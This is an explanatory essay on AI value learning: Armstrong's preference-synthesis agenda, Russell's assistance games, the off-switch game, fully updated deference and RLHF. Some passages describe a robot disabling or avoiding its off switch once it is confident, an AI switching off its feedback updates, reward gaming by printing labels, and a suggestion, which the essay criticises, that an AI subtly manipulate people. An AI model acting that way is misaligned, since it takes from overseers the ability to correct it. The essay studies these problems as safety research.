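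*Meta-preferences*, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, such as love for a particular person. Other meta-preferences concern how the AI combines preferences. For example, someone may want simple preferences to count for more, and the AI can apply that as it combines them. Armstrong excludes demands about the resulting utility function, such as that it be simple. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it in an ordering. This stops preferences from boosting themselves in a loop, but leaves open how to handle preferences that refer to themselves.

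Finally, the plan includes checks against disaster. The sum includes the subject's strong preference that nobody kill everyone, which gives some protection by counting against any combination that would lead to that outcome. Armstrong also wants the designers to test the method in toy environments and hold the result to a few of their own standards, perhaps with a last judge who can reject it. Those standards are the designers' preferences, which may differ from the subject's.

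### An illustration with two preferences

Suppose a man can spend the evening on the sofa, which scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for health, or at the gym, which scores 0 for pleasure and 1 for health. Pleasure has weight 5 and health has weight 3, so the sofa has the higher total, 5 to 3. He also wishes he cared more about his health. If this meta-preference doubles the weight of health, the gym has the higher total, 6 to 5. If it multiplies the weight by 1.5, the sofa is still ahead, 5 to 4.5. There may be nothing in his mind that determines which multiplier is right, in which case the designers' choice of method decides how he spends the evening.

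Armstrong accepts that such choices can greatly change the outcome, but hopes they won't much change how good it is. His example is a mixture of total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average. Shifting the mixture from 50/50 to 45/55 might lead a powerful AI to build a very different world, but few people hold their views so exactly that they would consider one mixture fine and the other a disaster.

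The hope looks reasonable for one evening, because the decision flips where the two options are nearly tied, so a small error in the weights does little harm. Over a hundred evenings, it depends on whether the hundredth evening on the sofa is worth as much as the first, which the weights don't settle. The last column below assumes diminishing returns, with pleasure and health each growing as the square root of the number of evenings spent on them.

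| Weight of health (pleasure is 5) | Best single evening | Best 100 evenings, plain addition | Best 100 evenings, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sofa | 100 sofa | 74 sofa, 26 gym |
| 4.5 | Sofa | 100 sofa | 55 sofa, 45 gym |
| 6 | Gym | 100 gym | 41 sofa, 59 gym |

With plain addition, the plan jumps from all sofa to all gym, and most people would consider both bad lives. With diminishing returns, it changes gradually, and all three versions look tolerable. So Armstrong's hope is plausible if the generalised preferences have diminishing returns, and he later relied on this feature of human values. Diminishing returns don't help with a preference that the method has missed. If the man also likes seeing his friends but the sum leaves this out, the plan won't include time with them, however sofa and gym are weighted.

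The choice of scale matters too. If the AI learns that perfect health for centuries is possible, that becomes the new 1 on the health scale. The benefit of an evening at the gym then shrinks to almost nothing, even though the man's feelings about the gym haven't changed.

### Why he wants a utility function, and what he leaves out

Human preferences are nothing like a utility function, and Armstrong says he has no special admiration for the form. He uses it mainly because it is stable. People with inconsistent preferences are swayed by the order in which offers arrive. As people gain the ability to alter their own minds, he expects this pressure to turn their preferences into something like a utility function anyway, and he would rather construct a good one deliberately than let them drift. Utility functions are also easier to move between agents and situations than other kinds of goal.

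This is close to Grace's view of coherence and weaker than the argument Shah criticised. Shah told Filan in 2020 that the stronger argument had once motivated his own work on inferring rewards. Perry, interviewing Armstrong, asked about people who want their preferences to depend on the order of events. Armstrong answered that a utility function can include the order. It can also include a strict moral rule, by giving 1 to histories that obey it and 0 to the rest. But because a utility function can express anything, the stability argument is only a reason to fix *some* function, and the difficult choices about what to put in it have to be made elsewhere in the method.

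Armstrong thought the plan had a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful to other approaches. He gave the Future of Life Institute an example of how it could help another approach. An AI designed to have a low impact must treat a nuclear war as a large effect and switching on an orange light as a small one. Both have effects that spread across the universe, and only human concerns make one of them important. Hitler and Gandhi would agree about this case, so such an AI needs some human preferences but not the full set of any one person's.

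The agenda covers one person at about one time. It does not settle how to combine different people's utility functions, or what to do about people who want others to suffer. It removes factual errors but keeps bad values, so a bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless the bigot has meta-preferences against bigotry. Armstrong accepts this because he distrusts attempts to idealise people. He imagined a version of himself who wished to be more compassionate, became so, and repeated the process until he valued rocks as much as humans and got rid of the humans to protect the mountains. Each step was an improvement by the standards of the step before. He therefore wants a result that stays near its starting point, though he concedes that people also want to keep growing morally and that he cannot fully explain how they could.

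He also expects people to reject the finished function, whatever it contains, because a machine has told them what they want. Involving them in building it might help. He also suggests that, if the function is fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let them change the function instead, since people who discovered the manipulation would trust it less. The objection seems right, and the suggestion conflicts with the care he takes elsewhere in the method to avoid influencing the person.

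### Objections and replies

Armstrong had claimed in his agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to generalise partial preferences, but Wei Dai could not see how. Dai values positive conscious experience but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He suggested that we would first need to understand how people do philosophy well enough to teach it to a machine. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not solve this problem and classed it as one of symbol grounding. That doesn't make it easier, because his method of grounding symbols relies on associations from ordinary experience, which fail for an unfamiliar physical system.

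Armstrong had argued that a clever AI would not abolish human contact just because contact is sometimes painful, since people obviously don't want total loneliness. A commenter replied that if a separate algorithm produces the AI's utility function, the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the algorithm works. Armstrong explained that he meant an AI that would itself approximate an ideal version of the synthesis. That answers the objection as stated, but it requires an ideal definition that is already right and an AI that already aims at it. He said both points needed more research.

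One sympathetic reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that it should produce a utility function. Even if we can recognise whether a *way of making decisions* is corrigible, expressing this as a utility function means translating it into scores for states of the world, and the AI must then work back from those scores to a way of deciding. Each translation can introduce errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places doubts of this kind in a longer debate over whether a utility function is a good model of human preferences.

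Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher who liked the agenda better than most such proposals, criticised its design in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Early work on image recognition used many hand-designed features, but large models with a lot of computing power eventually succeeded. Armstrong's scheme struck Steiner as another list of hand-designed parts. Steiner was especially doubtful about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

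When Perry raised the comparison, Armstrong answered that image recognition researchers know what success looks like and can check whether their hand-made rules help. He said values have no agreed answer to check against, and more data won't show that the method has oversimplified someone. He adds constraints by hand to rule out disasters that the data would permit. This is a good reason to have some constraints, and Steiner never suggested doing without human input. But it doesn't show that the particular parts Armstrong chose are the right ones, and the lack of a check makes that harder to find out.

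Steiner also worried about the level at which an AI describes people. Values appear in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and an AI trained only to predict will drift towards whatever level predicts best. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might happily become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned her preference as a description of her organs would forbid it. A commenter replied that this is ordinary generalisation, which any very capable AI must be good at, and that the AI could ask people about cases where its guesses disagree. Steiner answered that generalising well can mean predicting more answers like those already seen, predicting people's answers in new situations, or giving better answers than people would, and that skill at the first does not guarantee the others. Steiner also didn't trust people's answers about the far future. The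 commenter's proposal would suit a narrow learner that works in familiar situations, while Steiner's objection matters most for an ambitious one.

### Extending values to new situations

Armstrong later focused on what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world, which he calls *model splintering*. He gives an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), recorded after he had moved to the company Aligned AI. A classifier is trained on smiling faces labelled "happy" and unsmiling ones labelled "sad", with the word printed on each image. The face and the word always agree, so the training data can't show which one matters. Once an AI can change the text, it may get its reward by printing "happy" on a miserable face.

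Armstrong proposes that the AI notice that the two features no longer coincide and generate several candidates for what its goal might have meant. It can then ask a person, or act cautiously with all the candidates in mind. Armstrong regards asking as a stopgap for weak systems. He thinks it is harder to make sure the right candidate is included, and that an AI hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people has already solved most of the problem. He also believes, though he had not proved it, that this approach could solve part of the grounding problem, because actual happy people are a fairly simple explanation of such videos, far simpler than stock prices.

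Filan asked Armstrong how the AI would discard absurd candidates. Something in the world is always new, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, and a candidate could have a person's values reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong first suggested that odd candidates would cancel each other out. Filan pointed out that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, which would leave the AI with nothing to pursue. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't reverse like this, and to meta-preferences, since people say they don't want their values to flip for no reason. These are sensible grounds, but they bring back the methods of the 2019 agenda, including an assumption about how what people say relates to what they value.

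In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), Steiner proposes his own plan, which is still ambitious but doesn't use fixed categories. Given unlimited computing power, an AI would generate a huge variety of models of the world, each including some claim about what a person values. It would score the models using rules and human labels, then adjust the rules to fit the person's higher-order preferences. For example, it is easy to predict a smoker's behaviour by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but if he would rather be modelled as an addict, the rules should change to reflect that, and the process should run again. Steiner lists the steps that still need a "miracle", including choosing the first rules and translating between the AI's concepts and ours. He concludes that nobody yet knows how to do value learning, even by an impractical method.

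### Whether language models supply what was missing

Armstrong argued that people understand each other by instinct and can't explain how, so someone would have to build this ability into an AI deliberately. A commenter replied that we can't explain how we recognise cats either, and that general methods learned to do this better than special-purpose ones. Armstrong was willing to believe that the same methods could learn how people understand each other, given the right data, though he said this would not settle cases where human values are undefined.

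Language models have made this concession important. They learn from text in which people often explain one another's motives and mistakes, and that text contains many of the assumptions that Armstrong wanted someone to write down. If a current model is told about the woman who eats cake and complains about her diet, it will suggest that she has weak will. This doesn't refute the impossibility result, because the model has learned from human judgements as well as from behaviour. Someone still has to assume that those judgements are a good guide to values, but that is much less work than listing all the assumptions.

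In 2022 Steiner thought that imitating what people write about values might eventually work, but that such a system doesn't separate what people value from what they would say. It might not endorse the particular steps towards a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't recognise them as good. It would also copy human errors and might approve irreversible changes on weak evidence. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) questions the common assumption that a machine which matches people's preferences thereby matches their values. Li also quotes a 2025 warning by Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of how well language models fit different cultures. A model may predict the usual judgement in one society but be much worse at predicting what a particular person would want on reflection.

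Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. One of Armstrong's critics argued in 2019 that a superintelligent AI would surely know what people wanted, even if it didn't care, so the real task was making it try to help. Armstrong replied that it would know what people say they want and what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" is not defined until somebody adds assumptions. Both points can be true. A language model can give a usable answer about the cake, and its makers still have to get a system to act on that answer.

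The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a more modest plan based on this separation. An AI that had watched enough videos of people could form a decent concept of what nearly everyone regards as acceptable. Its makers could then motivate it to stay within that concept and, when unsure, to do nothing and consult its supervisor. However complicated the norms were, the makers would only have to point the AI at them once, which should take far less work than capturing one person's every preference. Armstrong doubted that such an AI could remain modest. He imagined an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, where either design would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Byrnes would have the AI stop and ask, which works as long as there is time to wait for the answer and people can judge the options better than the AI can.

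## Russell's machines that stay uncertain about human preferences

In Byrnes's plan, an AI stops and asks because its makers motivated it to. Stuart Russell wants machines to ask because asking helps them achieve their own goal. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, criticises the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine an objective and judge the machine by how well it achieves it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell proposes three principles instead:

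1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so the target is as broad as in ambitious value learning. An ambitious learner, however, works out a utility function and then maximises it. Russell's machine also maximises, but it plans on the assumption that it will learn more, and it treats whatever a person does, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about their preferences. Like a narrow learner, it therefore keeps consulting the person, and the main dispute is about how long it would continue to do so.

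### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put the idea into mathematics, in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each value that θ might have. At every turn both see the state, act and see what the other did, and both aim for the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

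This setup avoids a mistake that a robot could make with ordinary IRL, which is to see someone wanting coffee in the morning and start wanting coffee itself. The robot should learn to bring her coffee instead. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a woman needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

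Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she does what is best on her own, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this, and began by thinking every θ equally likely, learns only that θ is below 0.5. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She could instead make one of each to show that she is nearly indifferent. She would lose 0.02 in the first round and gain 4.1 in the second, provided the robot understands that she is teaching.

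The game also assumes that θ never changes and that the person knows θ. Rohin Shah therefore read it as a definition of what it would mean for a person and a robot to be rational together when the person's preferences are fixed, and warned against treating it as a blueprint for safe AI. In his summary of Russell's book for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described the book's full programme as some extension of the game that would use scientific knowledge to account for human irrationality and add up the preferences of everyone on the planet.

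### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

In Russell's best-known example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Robbie proposes the hotel and lets Harriet veto it, there is a 60% chance that she wants it, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she stops it. Deferring to her is worth

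0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The veto works like an off switch, so Robbie has a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that deferring is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, if the person always stops actions that are bad for her and allows the rest. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

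People make mistakes, however. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. A bad hotel costs her 20 on average, so deferring is now worth

0.6 × 30(1 − e) − 0.4 × 20e = 18 − 26e.

This is better than booking at once only when e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. The limit depends on how uncertain Robbie is. In the table, the hotel's average value stays at 10 while the range narrows.

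| Possible value of the hotel | Booking at once | Deferring, if Harriet never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0.31 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 0.20 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

By the last row Robbie is sure the hotel won't be bad for her, so asking gains nothing. Any chance that she vetoes it by mistake makes asking worse than booking.

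A constant error rate is rather harsh, since people are usually more careful when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which serious mistakes are rare. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track her interests. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were random. When the robot is nearly certain and the person is unreliable, the second term is larger. In the paper's example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer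 the toddler an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. But designers can't make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty makes a robot less useful as the number of actions it can choose from grows, so preserving the incentive to defer may sacrifice more usefulness as AI takes on more complicated decisions.

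### When deference ends

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objected to Russell's approach on the grounds that a machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. A machine that knows less than we do about its goal has a reason to defer to us, but it does better to learn everything it can from us and then stop deferring. MIRI called this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

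Suppose, in the hotel example, that Robbie could work out exactly what the hotel is worth to Harriet by studying her past bookings. It would then book only the hotels she wants, which is worth 18. Asking her risks a wrong answer, so it is worth 18 − 26e, or 15.4 if she errs one time in ten. Robbie therefore does better by keeping her away from the switch until it has finished studying, and then deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2016. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about her preferences, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose.

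Shah did not think this was bad in itself. If the machine's prior includes Harriet's true preferences and the machine reasons well, it stops deferring only once it knows what she wants better than she does, and she is better off. But we want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong, such as a prior that leaves out the truth, and uncertainty within a bad prior doesn't help there. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but whose uncertainty leaves out almost everything that matters. It means to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

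A prior can also end deference too early even when it leaves nothing out. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the range in the hotel example to −10 to 90, so that the robot is 90% sure the booking is good. Booking at once is now worth 40 and deferring 40.5, and an error rate of about 1.2% removes the difference. At 2%, the robot would book even after hearing a refusal, because about 16% of refusals would be mistakes, and a good hotel is worth 45 on average while a bad one loses only 5 on average.

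Neth concludes that the approach replaces the problem of writing the right reward function with that of writing the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. That seems too pessimistic, because a prior only has to give enough probability to the truth, whereas a fixed reward function has to be right. But judging by the numbers, "enough" can be a lot. The numbers matter more for irreversible actions, such as a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange, an example Neth borrows from Russell's book. Neth adds that some machines might not seek the information at all. For example, one that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

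### Irrational people and changing preferences

Russell agrees that people are irrational and argues that machines have to understand how. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played moves that guaranteed his defeat. The sensible conclusion is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. A machine can draw that conclusion only if it knows something about the mental processes behind his moves.

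Russell and several colleagues also argued in 2017 that a robot should not always obey someone who behaves irrationally, so some failures to defer are correct, as with the toddler in the car. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way of solving assistance games that no longer requires the person to be rational. Both replies are useful, but the machine still needs a model of the person's mistakes, and the game doesn't guarantee that this model is right. The impossibility result for learning from behaviour therefore applies to the third principle too. Russell hopes that psychology and related sciences can supply the missing assumptions.

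A separate difficulty is that preferences can change. In the book's opening chapter, Russell argues that the algorithms that choose social media content change users' preferences as well as learning them. Their objective is clicks, and they can get more by making users more predictable, for instance by pushing them towards extreme political views. A machine whose objective is to satisfy preferences could have a similar reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. An off switch gives little protection, because someone who has come to like the result won't want to press it.

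Russell suggests that machines should learn which *processes* of preference change people find acceptable, a kind of meta-preference. This is better than asking which new preferences people would like, since wanting to have a preference often means already having it. The basic assistance game can't express any of this because it treats a person's preferences, θ, as fixed.

### Shah's case for continuing feedback

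Shah reached a similar position by a different argument. In the third part of *Value Learning*, he compares ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Someone who could predict the weather, the friction of the road and every other driver could in principle write out all the steering in advance. In practice small errors would build up, so engineers give the car sensors and let it correct its course. Likewise, a utility function learned once has to specify in advance what is best in situations nobody has imagined. Shah argues that an AI that acts for a long time without such a function needs to keep getting information about what people want. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that improve themselves.

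The obvious way to supply feedback gives an AI a reason to disable it. If the AI always maximises its current estimate of the reward and updates that estimate when people respond, it will score disabling the updates as a good plan, because a new estimate would lead it to stop pursuing what it now scores highly. An AI that is uncertain about the true reward function and trying to satisfy it doesn't have this problem, because it benefits from learning more about that function. Shah therefore accepts Russell's idea as the solution to this one problem.

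Two other problems remain, because the assistance game assumes they don't arise. People may be unable to judge what a very capable AI proposes, and they don't fully know what they want. Shah was optimistic about the first problem because AI tools could help people judge, and if only the hardest questions were left, the AI would probably have learned enough to avoid a catastrophe. The second problem means that someone also has to look after how people form their values and protect them from manipulation as they do.

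Shah's argument also suggests a partial answer to the problem of fully updated deference. Russell's machine is trying to learn a person's preferences about everything, so it needs her less as it learns. A narrow learner helps with her current instrumental goals, which change as her circumstances do, so it always has more to learn from her. But people have to keep giving good feedback for as long as the AI operates. Shah still gives that work a central place. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a post he co-wrote, calls human oversight critical to keeping AI safe.

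He also told a commenter that deciding how an uncertain agent *should* reason was not the main problem, because even with a complete answer, nobody would know how to get a neural network to reason that way.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, used a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the player can see the plan. They earn a point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point each time either does so incorrectly.

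With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the program then uses these predictions to search for good moves.

The researchers first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated player, which needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero's help. AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house, while an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper built about 3%. Then 16 people each built a house alone and with three different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human, and they needed significantly fewer actions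 with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

The choice of mistake model made a large difference. Simulated players that only maximised their reward predicted real players badly, and assistants that trained with them did worst. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. In this narrow domain, a small amount of data was enough to build a usable model of human behaviour.

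This is good evidence that machines can solve fairly large assistance games, but much weaker evidence about the off switch or human values in general. During training, the program had the finished plan of every house and could use it to correct the assistant's guesses, but nobody has such a plan for what a person values. The game also had no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one given the full training that language models receive.

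They suggest applying the method to language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge knows the task. The written description of the task would have to capture what a real user wants.

### How companies train models now

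Most general AI assistants first learn to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to produce answers that people rate highly. Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that people also decide which values and safeguards a model should have. Some companies write these down. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

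RLHF is mostly narrow value learning in Shah's sense. It often involves learning an explicit reward function from people's ratings, but developers use that function to improve answers to the kinds of request they expect, without assuming that a far more capable AI could safely maximise it. A constitution is not value learning in the strict sense, because the company states the values instead of inferring them, though the model still has to learn from human writing what a word like "honest" means in a particular case.

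Neither method gives a model the kind of uncertainty Russell wants. In an assistance game, a person's approval is evidence about the goal, but RLHF rewards the approval itself, so an answer that fools the rater gets as much reward as a correct one. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF usually compares single replies, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant.
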